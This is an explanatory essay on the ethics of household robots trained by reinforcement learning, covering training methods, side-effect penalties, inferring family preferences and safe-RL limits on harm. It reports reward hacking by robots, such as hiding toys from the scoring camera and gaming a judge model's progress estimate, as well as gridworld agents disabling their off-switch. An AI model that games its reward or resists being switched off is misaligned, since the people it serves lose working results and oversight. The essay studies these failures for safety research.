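# The ethics of reinforcement learning robots in homes

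## How a household robot learns, and what is in homes now

Household robots do physical chores in private homes, and most of those in use today do a single job. Rivière and Denain (2026) put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at 10 billion dollars in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI. Several companies are now building robots that do many chores, such as picking up toys, folding laundry and making beds. Engineers train these robots instead of programming each movement. The robots learn partly by copying people and partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that score higher.

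Ethical questions about these robots concern what harm they may do, who has to agree to their presence, whose rules they follow and who is responsible for them. People have long asked the same questions about cars, guard dogs and hired help. Reinforcement learning changes some of the answers because the robot learns to maximize a score that stands in for what people want, and because it makes mistakes as it practices.

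In one hypothetical household, two parents live with a three-year-old, a fifteen-year-old, a grandmother with mild dementia, and a dog. A cleaner comes once a week. The parents have a robot that tidies and fetches things. They are its owners because they paid for it and accepted the terms of its maker, the company that trains, sells and updates it. The children, the grandmother, the cleaner and any dinner guests are bystanders because the robot moves among them and films them as it works, but they have not accepted any terms.

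### Policy, reward, value and advantage

Training changes only the robot's policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. In the newest household robots, the policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. The network consists of billions of numbers and contains no written rule for a specific task, such as putting toys in a basket.

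The reward is a number, and training changes the robot's behavior to increase it. A tidying robot might get a point for each toy in the basket, or all its points at once when the floor is clear. The designers choose the reward as a stand-in for what the family wants, and anything they leave out has no effect on the score.

A reward that comes only at the end of a chore gives little guidance about the hundreds of small movements before it. In RL, the robot therefore often also learns to estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on if it keeps following its current policy. *π*0.6* (2025), a plain-language account of a training method by the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses chess as an example. The value of a position is the player's chance of winning from there, and a good move raises that chance.

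Engineers call the change the advantage of an action. Over a stretch of N steps it is:

advantage = reward collected during the N steps + value at the end of them − value at the start

Suppose the robot loses one point per step, and the value function (the network that estimates value) gives −40, meaning the job should take forty more steps. Ten steps later, the robot has lost ten points. If it now has the toy in its gripper and the estimate is −25, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, meaning the job should take five fewer steps than first estimated. If it has knocked the toy under the sofa and the estimate has dropped to −60, the advantage is −30.

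The same arithmetic helps to find the earlier mistake behind a later failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the handled filter basket into an espresso machine because it gripped the handle at a bad angle. A good value function's estimate drops at the moment of the grip, before the insertion fails.

The remaining part of learning is exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. A robot that always repeats its most reliable way of lifting a mug will never find a better one, but some of the other ways it tries will drop the mug.

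### Copying people, and its limits

Much of what household robots can do now comes from imitation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that a person usually steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The trained model does roughly what the person did.

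A robot that learns by copying people will sometimes place its gripper slightly wrong, which leaves it in a situation that its training recordings don't cover. There it is more likely to make a bigger error, which takes it even further from those recordings. According to Physical Intelligence, imitation alone readily gets a robot to succeed about half of the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The company argues that compounding errors are less of a problem for a chatbot that picks an odd word, because the mistake doesn't change the physical situation it has to act in next.

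The remedy is to train the robot on its own errors. Copying them would only teach it to repeat them, so training needs a measure, such as advantage, to tell the good parts of a bad attempt from the rest.

### RECAP, one method from start to finish

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the company's account, describes a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The team tested it on a pair of fixed arms with simple grippers and three cameras, a much simpler machine than a walking humanoid. The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso on a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes.

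Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. The team already uses reinforcement learning at this stage, estimating which of the recorded actions brought a task closer to completion. The team then adjusts the model to one task by training it only to imitate further demonstrations, after which the robot begins to practise.

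The robot attempts the task repeatedly, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who takes over the controls when it errs, which produces a recording of how to recover from that error. Human raters then judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and the team reduces their judgements to a single label, success or failure. The reward is calculated from this label. The robot receives minus one for every step, then zero at the end of a successful attempt or a large penalty at the end of a failed one. Its score therefore reflects only speed and completion, apart from whatever the raters chose to count as failure.

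Next the team trains the value function, a separate, smaller network, on all the attempts so far. It uses the camera images and the instruction to predict how many steps remain until success. On a recording of a failed attempt, its estimate worsens at the moment of the mistake.

The team uses these estimates to compute the advantage of every recorded action, then sorts the actions into positive and negative. The dividing line varies by task. In the first phase of training, the team sets it at the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions for the task, so an action can count as positive without being above average. Actions that come from a human correction always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts, because the team assumes that experts correct well. Amin and colleagues concede elsewhere that even experts cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality.

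Finally, the team retrains the policy on all the data, including failures, with a short text tag on each action that marks its advantage as positive or negative. The network learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot runs, the software supplies the positive tag so that the network produces the better kind. The team can repeat the whole process, restarting each time from the original pre-trained model because building on the last round's model risks gradual drift.

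Practice improved performance most on the hardest tasks. Successful completions per hour more than doubled for making espresso and folding a varied pile of laundry, and failures fell by about half. Amin and colleagues report success rates above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In endurance tests, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and spent over two hours without interruption folding unfamiliar clothes in a home that was new to it.

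The doubling from before to after practice can't be credited to RL alone, because the practice data included human corrections as well as the robot's own attempts. Two smaller experiments left out the corrections. In one, four robots folded T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts per round, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. The other aimed to correct a tendency to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. Two rounds of 600 attempts, also without new demonstrations, brought success to 97%. This is decent evidence that trial and reward can change a robot's behavior without anyone showing it what to do.

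In the box-assembly results, throughput dropped after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. Further training can make a robot worse at its job for a while, which matters little in a workshop but more if the retrained policy goes straight to customers.

### Where the practice happens

The collar experiment took 1,200 attempts at one shirt from one starting position. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, that is up to 67 hours of robot time. Few families would tolerate that much practice at home, so where a robot practices is a commercial question as well as an ethical one.

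Simulation is the least expensive place to train a robot, because it can fall over a million times without breaking anything. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, trained the lowest-level controller of an earlier system entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. It varied the simulated conditions widely so that the skill would carry over to real robots. Simulations reproduce cloth, liquids and small children much less accurately than floors, so some practice has to be physical.

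Most of the physical practice in RECAP happened under the company's control, with staff to reset the scene, label the outcome and intervene. The paper lists this dependence on human effort as a limitation. It also describes the method's exploration as fairly naive. The robot does what already seems best, and new solutions come from randomness in the policy or from human corrections.

A maker can also learn from its fleet, all the robots in its customers' homes. Each robot sends back recordings of what it tried, the maker retrains the policy on the combined recordings, and every robot receives the new version. A mug that slips in one kitchen can then change how robots lift mugs in thousands of others. Physical Intelligence expects robots' own experience to become "potentially the largest source of data", and it invited companies with robots already at work to collaborate. Homes also supply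 imitation data. Rivière and Denain note that an earlier Physical Intelligence model learned to tidy from data gathered in around 104 homes, and some companies collect such data through cleaning services.

The last possibility is learning in a single home, where each robot adapts to one family and two robots of the same model come to behave differently. Both this and fleet learning are forms of learning after deployment, meaning any change to the policy based on what robots do in customers' homes. RECAP, as published, would suit fleet learning better because it works in batches. The team collects data, retrains the policy, and then installs it, which gives the maker a chance to test the new policy before anyone lives with it. Amin and colleagues call continuous updating a promising direction for future work.

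### Robots for the home in late 2026

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks on a five-step scale, from "early research stage" through "significant limits in lab", "validated in lab" and "pilot deployment" to "production deployment". They rated none of the six above "validated in lab".

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
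| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | One model worked in homes outside its training data, though often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces; none did the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had lifted the bag from an indoor bin and closed it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Demonstrations with spillage and water on the leaves |
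| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Single skills such as an omelette or a sandwich |

They identified transfer, the ability to cope with new rooms and new objects, as the main bottleneck. They were less worried about speed. Household robots took two to ten times as long as a person, but an owner who is out at work may not care.

Seven months later Figure announced the largest public test of transfer so far. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without new training. The robots, controlled by a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press.

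腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, an article by Tencent's technology news desk, sets out the strict scoring rules. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, a partly finished job earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure had trained the robots on these three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. The policy stayed fixed during testing, so the robots did not learn from what they did in the 30 homes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that one tidying demonstration took about a minute and a half and that folding four towels took more than five minutes.

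A 56% success rate is still low for a family. At that rate, a robot that tidied once an evening would leave the job unfinished, or need someone to step in, about three evenings a week.

Figure's result is mainly evidence about learning from people. The company ran the same trials with a second model that had identical task training but had not first been pre-trained on a large collection of human behaviour, and that model completed 9% of them. By the time Figure published *Introducing Index*, contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos to the collection and received 15 million dollars for them. Since the human data was the only difference, the comparison does not show how much RL contributed, if anything. Figure trained its earlier controller through practice in simulation on a scale that usually means RL, but that kind of training is for controlling the robot's body and is little evidence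 of how the robot decides what to do with a towel.

Neither Figure's robot nor Physical Intelligence's arms are ordinary consumer goods. *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, a newsletter article, reports that Figure's chief executive promised only a small number of test robots in homes during 2026. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that in early October 2026 Figure's rival 1X was taking pre-orders for its humanoid, NEO, at 20,000 dollars, or 499 dollars a month, and promising the first American deliveries within the year. Salvador treats these dates as company plans and warns against reading them as proof of widespread use.

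NEO comes with what 1X calls basic autonomy. For a chore NEO can't do, the owner can book a remote human operator, who sees through the robot's cameras and can steer it. Some of the skill NEO appears to have may therefore be the operator's. Rivière and Denain describe 1X's approach as deriving actions from a model trained to generate video. This is neither RL nor imitation of an operator in the usual sense, and it is unclear how much RL 1X adds on top.

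The robot in the example household is a little ahead of the market. There is already a policy that works in unfamiliar rooms a bit more than half of the time and a method that improves a policy through trial and reward, and makers want data from homes. But no robot in the trials of 2025 and 2026 yet does all its learning by RL in a home while a family lives there.

### How it differs from a dishwasher

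A robot trained by reinforcement learning acts on a policy it learned in training, rather than on instructions an engineer wrote. If a dishwasher floods the kitchen, an engineer can trace the fault to a valve or a line of code. If the robot sweeps a grandmother's pills into the toy basket, the engineer can replay the recording and study the training data, but won't find an instruction about pills. Makers learn what a policy does largely by testing it, which is also why its safety is hard to prove.

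A robot's behaviour can change after it is sold. A dishwasher may also receive new software, but somebody wrote that change and can describe it. A retrained policy can differ in ways its maker never intended and did not check for. The grandmother may have learned over several months that the robot waits when she stands in the doorway. She cannot know whether it will still wait after an update, and because of her memory she is the person least able to learn its new behaviour.

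The robot improves by learning from failures, its own or other robots', and the maker has a good deal of choice about where they happen. They can happen in simulation, in a laboratory with staff standing by, or in customers' kitchens, where the practice is most realistic and costs the maker least. In this household, the person nearest the falling mug would often be a three-year-old.

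## Belongings and the damage a reward does not count

A robot can put every toy in the basket but scratch the dining table on the way. If the scratch does not lower its reward, training will not discourage it from taking the same route again. The scratch is a side effect, a change to the home that the task did not require and the reward does not count.

A robot can also get housework wrong in other ways. If it drops a toy truck and cracks a tile, that is an accident, because it failed to make the movement it attempted. If it gets stuck in a doorway and the toys stay on the floor, it has failed the task. If it pushes the toys under the sofa, out of view of the camera used to score the floor, it has hacked its reward, which means it scored well without doing what the parents wanted.

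*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects and reward hacking with an imaginary office cleaning robot. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect), and it covers messes with material it can't see through (reward hacking). The paper uses "accident" more broadly, for any unintended harm from a badly designed learning system, including side effects.

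The narrower sense is useful because the remedies differ. Better hands prevent accidents, and 1X's NEO has hands with touch sensing and force control (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*). But a robot with excellent hands will still slide the basket across the varnish if that is the fastest way to get a full score.

Reward hacking already happens in robot learning. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots whose only reward comes from an AI model watching video, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were poor at scoring progress. The robots mostly failed by finding behavior that raised the model's estimate of progress without solving the task. The models missed brief events and gave partial credit when an object was only close to its target. A tidying robot rewarded this way could earn points by holding a toy next to the basket.

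### What a success label hides

RECAP's reward tracks only time and success, so a lot depends on what counts as failure, which Amin and colleagues define for each task. An espresso attempt fails if the robot makes a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. A laundry attempt succeeds if the garment ends up folded and stacked on the table in time, and the criteria don't include the state of the table. A rater who noticed a fresh scratch might still have failed the attempt, but the label has only two values, so if the attempt passed, the scratch itself would not lower the reward.

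*PAKT* (2026), a study of robots learning assembly work, uses a similar reward. A small network scores images from the wrist camera for success, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if the score is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Anything the arm knocks over outside the camera's view has no effect on the reward.

In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) labeled 2,301 recordings of real robots from 23 sources for harmful events such as collisions, spills and damage. A third of the recordings contained one. Of the runs labeled successful, 38.9% involved a harmful event, a repeated attempt at a step, or both. Several of the sources are collections of robot failures, so these rates may not match those in homes. *SafeCasa* (2026), a dataset of simulated household tasks, includes similar successes, such as runs where the gripper releases an object too early and it happens to land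 in the right place.

Navasardyan and colleagues also found that training only on successes did not remove the harm in a simulation where a robot learned by imitation to put a named object in a basket. Harm meant any collision or drop, or any object knocked over or moved. With a small training set, 47% of runs involved harm when the team picked examples at random, 40% when it picked only successes, and 32% when it picked the examples with the best overall quality. With four times as much data, the rate was 30% to 33% for all three methods.

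Automated judges can't yet reliably assess the damage a reward leaves out. The best of eleven AI models reached 57% balanced accuracy when rating the severity of harm on three levels, where guessing would give 33%. People comparing two videos also sometimes overlooked a brief harmful event.

### The price of a vase

Suppose tidying the living room earns 10 points and every second costs 0.1. A short path past a vase saves 4 seconds and carries a 2% chance of breaking it. The expected gain from the short path is:

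gain = 4 × 0.1 − 0.02 × price of the vase

If the reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, the short path gains the robot 0.4, and the robot takes it every time. A penalty of 10, equal to the reward for the whole task, only reduces that gain to 0.2. The robot goes around once the penalty exceeds 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20, twice the reward for the task.

A robot that takes the risk every evening breaks a vase about once in fifty evenings and saves 200 seconds over that time. A penalty of 20 points therefore values the vase at only 200 seconds of the robot's time, or about four cents at the $499 a month that 1X charges for NEO. Almost any penalty that reflected the vase's real value would protect it, so the problem arises when the penalty is left at zero.

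Setting penalties by hand is still hard. The penalty needed rises as the risk falls, so at a 0.1% chance of breakage it would be 400 points. The robot also has to learn what the risk is, and if it learned only by trial, 1,200 attempts at the short path would break about 24 vases. Someone also has to think of the vase before they can set a penalty for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a home contains many other things a robot could damage, including electrical sockets and walls, and that a designer may not be able to list them all. Ten years later, in the safety tests of *LEASH* (2026), a human reviewer still decides the label of every simulated run because the team cannot define every possible hazard in advance.

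### Penalties for changing the home

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers looked for a general penalty that would cover damage to belongings the reward did not mention, such as a vase. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing any difference between the current state of the home and its state when the robot started. They noted that a robot penalized this way would resist all change, including change made by people.

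Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the problem into two choices. One is the baseline, the state to compare the home with, and the other is how to measure the distance from it. At each step the robot receives:

task reward − β × distance between the home and the baseline

The number β sets how much the penalty matters. For the distance they proposed relative reachability. The reachability of a state is 1 if the robot is already there, lower the longer it would take to get there, and 0 if it can't get there at all. The distance is then:

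average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the home as it is now)

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. With all three intact, all eight states are reachable. Breaking one vase makes four of them permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5 (ignoring how long each state takes to reach). Breaking all three leaves only one state reachable, for a penalty of 7/8. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so once one vase was broken, the robot would have no reason to spare the others.

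The team tested the combinations in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent that takes the shortest path pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The agent took the longer path with relative reachability but not with the cruder measure.

The other two tests exposed bad baselines. In one, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a hungry customer. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline and relative reachability as its distance measure, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer could not undo eating it. In the example household, the same penalty would give the robot a reason to move the fifteen-year-old's sandwich out of reach.

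A second possible baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. In the third test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

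Krakovna and colleagues got the best results with a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the robot's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped only that action. Combined with relative reachability, this baseline passed all three tests. But it can miss damage. In their example, a car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. A similar problem arises if a robot carrying the grandmother's teapot would drop it when switched off. They also chose β by checking each agent against a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted, which no maker has for a private home. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld.

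### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured change by what the robot could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and estimates how much reward it could earn on each. The robot then receives:

task reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|) ÷ (sum of Qᵢ(doing nothing))

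Qᵢ(action) is the total reward the agent could collect on extra goal i after taking the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase changes the reward the agent could collect on every goal that involves the vase. The extra goals can be arbitrary. The team drew 30 at random, and even five were enough to prevent a side effect in the box puzzle.

In five gridworld tests, the agent had to avoid trapping a box, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. A version that planned with a perfect model of the world passed all five, but one that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. A version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked the pallet.

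The penalty can also keep the robot from finishing its task. With λ above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and the agent could then earn nothing on the other goals. *RLVP* (2026), a later study of combining penalties with rewards, calls a related failure the inaction trap. Training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in what the robot could do as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a robot that avoids being switched off keeps more options, and they wanted to penalize that. Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages improvements people want. If the robot frees a jammed drawer, it can do more than before and is penalized for it.

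### Inferring wishes from the state of the room

A penalty on change treats wanted and unwanted change alike. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to tell them apart by using the state of the home as evidence. For example, if people have lived among vases for years and the vases are intact, they probably care about vases.

For each possible set of preferences, their algorithm considers the ways a person with those preferences might have acted before the robot arrived. It adds up the probabilities of every past that ends in the room as the robot finds it:

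P(room as found | preferences) = sum of P(past | preferences) over all pasts that end in this room

The method infers the preferences that make the room's observed state most likely. The robot then maximizes the inferred reward plus the designer's specified reward, weighted by λ. The researchers compared this method with a simple penalty on change and with relative reachability.

| Test | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
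| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase on the robot's path | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Moving toy train on the path | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples to pick, no task given | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | Partly | Partly | Passed |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase where the person never walked | Passed | Passed | Failed |

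Under the simple penalty, the agent broke the toy train to stop it from moving. Using up a battery is irreversible, so under both penalties the agent left the batteries alone and the train ran out of power. The agent with inferred preferences saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, so it supplied the next battery.

The agent broke the last vase because the person in the simulation had never had a reason to walk near it, so finding it intact was no evidence that anyone had taken care. When the person's starting position was not treated as known, the algorithm accounted for more possible pasts and the agent left the vase intact. Shah and colleagues supplied the rules of each simulated world and the list of features that might matter, and they call these assumptions unrealistic. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later treated the state of a home as one of several kinds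 of evidence about preferences, along with direct reward and punishment.

Another idea was to infer the missing penalties from how people behave elsewhere. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simulated a robot that earned 20 points for fetching milk and lost 1 per step, in a room with 16 babies that the reward did not mention. They added a reward or penalty wherever the robot's choices differed sharply from human ones, and the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. The human data was also simulated, using rules about babies. Even with real data, a robot could learn little from other people's habits about which papers matter in a particular house.

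### From gridworlds to breakable objects

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation by adjusting the strength of the penalty during use, with a mathematical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That guarantee suits wine glasses better than the only photograph of a dead grandfather, because a robot could keep its rate of losses low and still destroy something irreplaceable.

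*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a deeper objection to attainable utility preservation and a related method. Both protect the agent's own options, which may not be the futures people care about. The paper also describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns a penalty from feedback and lets the robot give up a fixed amount of task performance, called slack, to avoid side effects. In the vase example, a slack of 0.4 points, or 4% of the task, would let the robot take the longer path, but someone would still have to teach it that vases matter.

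Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure physical damage directly. Their simulator gives each object a health value that starts at 100 and falls with impact, pressure, heat, cold or spilled liquid. For mechanical damage, the loss at each moment is:

damage = fragility × max(0, load − threshold)

A wine glass has a low threshold and high fragility, and a saucepan the reverse. The simulator can subtract damage from the reward, so breaking a vase lowers the reward without anyone writing a rule about vases. The benchmark has 32 household tasks in which a robot can reach the goal by a damaging shortcut, and Balaji and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with this signal reduced damage. For scratches and breakages, this is the most practical of these proposals because it works with realistic objects and can shape a robot's training before it enters a home. But it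 measures only physical damage, so a letter that the robot lays gently in the recycling bin still has a health of 100.

### What the family loses

An object's market price is what it would cost to buy another. That price may be all that matters for the vase, and the robot needs only a rough estimate of it. An object has sentimental value because of its history with a particular person, so an identical copy would not have that value. A camera can't detect that history, most of which happened before the robot arrived.

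A drawing by the three-year-old lies crumpled under the table. It has no market price, and to a camera it looks much like a flyer. Relative reachability treats the two alike, because destroying either one rules out the same share of possible states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, with weights learned from human feedback, but then people have to supply the missing values. Inference from the state of the room would protect a drawing taped to the fridge, because somebody put it there. This drawing's position doesn't show that anyone wants to keep it, and since the parents have asked the robot to clear the floor, the position is evidence for removing it.

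The grandmother's letters are a different case. They have stood in piles in her room for years, and Shah and colleagues found that the longer something has survived, the stronger the evidence that a person cares about it. But their model includes only one person. In this home, the parents may dislike the piles and have left them alone to avoid an argument. A robot can infer from the room that someone wanted the letters there or put up with them, but not who.

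Ownership within a family is often informal. The parents probably paid for the child's paper and crayons, yet most families would call the drawing hers. Paying for the robot gives the parents no claim to the grandmother's letters, which are hers whether or not she remembers what is in them. A tidying robot needs to know whose things it is moving, because the parents' approval is enough for their own old magazines but not for the grandmother's letters.

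How far a loss can be undone matters as much as its size. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot should throw away things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as a stray candy wrapper, and set aside things that might, such as a stray cellphone. A household robot could go further and throw nothing away itself, putting every doubtful paper in a box for the parents to empty once a week. It would then not need to estimate what the drawing is worth, and if it boxed something by mistake, someone would spend a minute looking for it. This is a better safeguard than any of the formulas above, at least for things that can be moved without damage.

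A robot that squares up the grandmother's piles of letters breaks nothing, and in principle it could put every sheet back. But she may find a letter by where it lies, and with mild dementia she may not be able to learn a new arrangement, so she could lose the use of her letters even though they are all intact.

### Asking the family

One solution is that the robot should ask the family, who know which papers matter and can answer a question about a drawing in a few seconds. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, built an agent that does this in gridworlds. In a setting where it has already asked f questions, it asks again with probability pᶠ. With p at 0.5, it always asks the first time, then half of the time, then a quarter. With p at 0.99, it takes 69 questions for the chance to drop to a half. The parent in these experiments was a program that always gave perfect answers, so they did not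 test what happens when a person makes mistakes or tires of the questions.

Asking less as things become familiar keeps the number of questions down, but it makes the robot unlikely to ask when the crumpled paper on the living room floor is a drawing. After dozens of flyers, crumpled paper there is about as familiar to the robot as anything in the house.

Asking about everything creates problems too. Five questions an evening come to 1,825 a year, and a parent who answers "yes, bin it" most of the time will probably stop looking. The reward also discourages questions. In the vase example, the robot loses 3 of the 10 points by waiting 30 seconds for an answer. If there is a 5% chance that a piece of paper matters, asking is worthwhile only if throwing away a paper that matters would be worse than losing 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 points. The robot would therefore need a point value for the drawing before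 it could decide whether to ask about it.

Makers could leave waiting time out of the score, or reward good questions directly. They would probably have to train robots to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of small AI agents that use software tools, no trained version learned to ask which contact a request meant when this was unclear. The study concludes that agents need positive examples of asking.

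Questions work best together with the box. The robot sets doubtful things aside, and once a week a parent goes through them all at a convenient time. The grandmother is the person to ask about the letters, but she may agree in the morning and look for them in the afternoon. The parents could instead close her room to the robot. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a study of how to limit the harm from robot failures, objects that no-go zones restrict where a robot can work and make it less efficient. Here the robot would leave one room untidied, which is a small loss if the letters stay where she can find them.

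## Physical risk to children and other people

Injuries such as scalds and broken arms are harder to put right than lost or broken belongings. Families still accept some risk of injury when they live with stairs, kettles and dogs, or drive their children to school. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives several definitions of safety, one of which is controlling dangers "to attain an acceptable level of risk". That definition doesn't specify who must find the risk acceptable.

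In the example household, the parents accept the risk to get a tidy floor. The three-year-old did not choose the robot and cannot judge what it might do. She may sit still for ten minutes and then run under an arm that is lowering a basket. Robots have had little training around children like her, because makers cannot let a robot learn by trial and error how hard it may bump a toddler. She is also easier to hurt. Engineers base limits on contact force largely on tests on adults, and a push that makes an adult step back can knock her over.

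The grandmother is in a similar position. Her dementia makes it harder for her to predict what the robot will do, and a fall that would bruise one of the parents could break her hip. The cleaner can predict the robot better, but she has to work near it to keep her job.

### A limit on expected harm

Safe RL is the part of reinforcement learning that tries to keep harm within bounds while the robot pursues its reward. It usually adds a second number, the cost, which counts harm or danger. The cost might go up by 1 whenever the robot carries something hot within half a meter of a person. Training then aims to:

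maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The limit d is the cost that the designers allow per episode, meaning one run of a task. Many methods enforce it by training the robot on a combined score:

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit. It works like the penalty on breaking a vase, except that the designers choose how much harm to allow and training finds the penalty that achieves it, so they don't have to decide how many points to deduct for a scald. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies this to VLAs, with collisions as the cost, and trains the policy in a learned simulation of the world so that its early mistakes don't cause real collisions.

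The weakness is that d limits only the average cost across episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a limit of 25 that has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same criticism, that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

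A low average rate of incidents per robot can still mean a lot of harm across a fleet. If a maker limits each robot to an average of 0.01 incidents a day, a family with one robot could see an incident about every hundred days, and a fleet of 10,000 robots could cause 100 incidents a day without exceeding the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming also measured the worst episodes of five standard safe-RL methods on simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach targets among hazards. They ran each trained policy 100 times and averaged the safety cost of the worst ten runs, which came to between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies exceeded the limit on average too. The one method that kept its average below the limit earned about a ninth of the reward of the best methods, and its worst runs still averaged 5.6 times the limit.

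Stronger constraints did not fix this. In 38 further training runs with four kinds of them, the reward fell to almost nothing before the worst runs came within the limit. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods preserved both reward and safety. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst runs can be controlled when a policy can often be both safe and successful in the same episode. If they are right, a living room with a toddler is a hard case, because the toys the robot has to pick up lie where she is playing.

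Designers can use alternatives to a limit on average cost. Gu and colleagues describe one that requires the total cost of an episode to stay below a bound with at least a set probability, and others that apply at every step. Either kind is closer to what a parent wants than a limit on the average. However, Gu and colleagues also warn that a limit of zero can ruin performance.

### Shields and limits on exploration

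A shield is a separate piece of software that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes two forms. If the robot chooses from a list of actions, the shield removes the unsafe ones. If the robot outputs continuous movements, the shield replaces an unsafe command with a permitted one. A household shield might cap the speed of the arm whenever a person is within a meter.

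A shield can work from the start of training, when a learning robot is most erratic. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software computes the shield from a model of a gridworld before training starts. In one test, an opponent chases the agent, and the shield is built to handle the opponent's worst possible move at every step. The agent can then learn its task without having to get caught to learn which moves are unsafe.

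A shield relies on a good model of what can happen next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a shield's guarantee holds only if that model is valid and the shield is always on. For robot arms, *X-Safe* (2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee against collisions, but only in surroundings where almost nothing moves, so it would not apply in a room with a three-year-old. A shield could assume, as in the gridworld, that the child will always make the worst possible move, but the robot would then stand still for as long as she was nearby.

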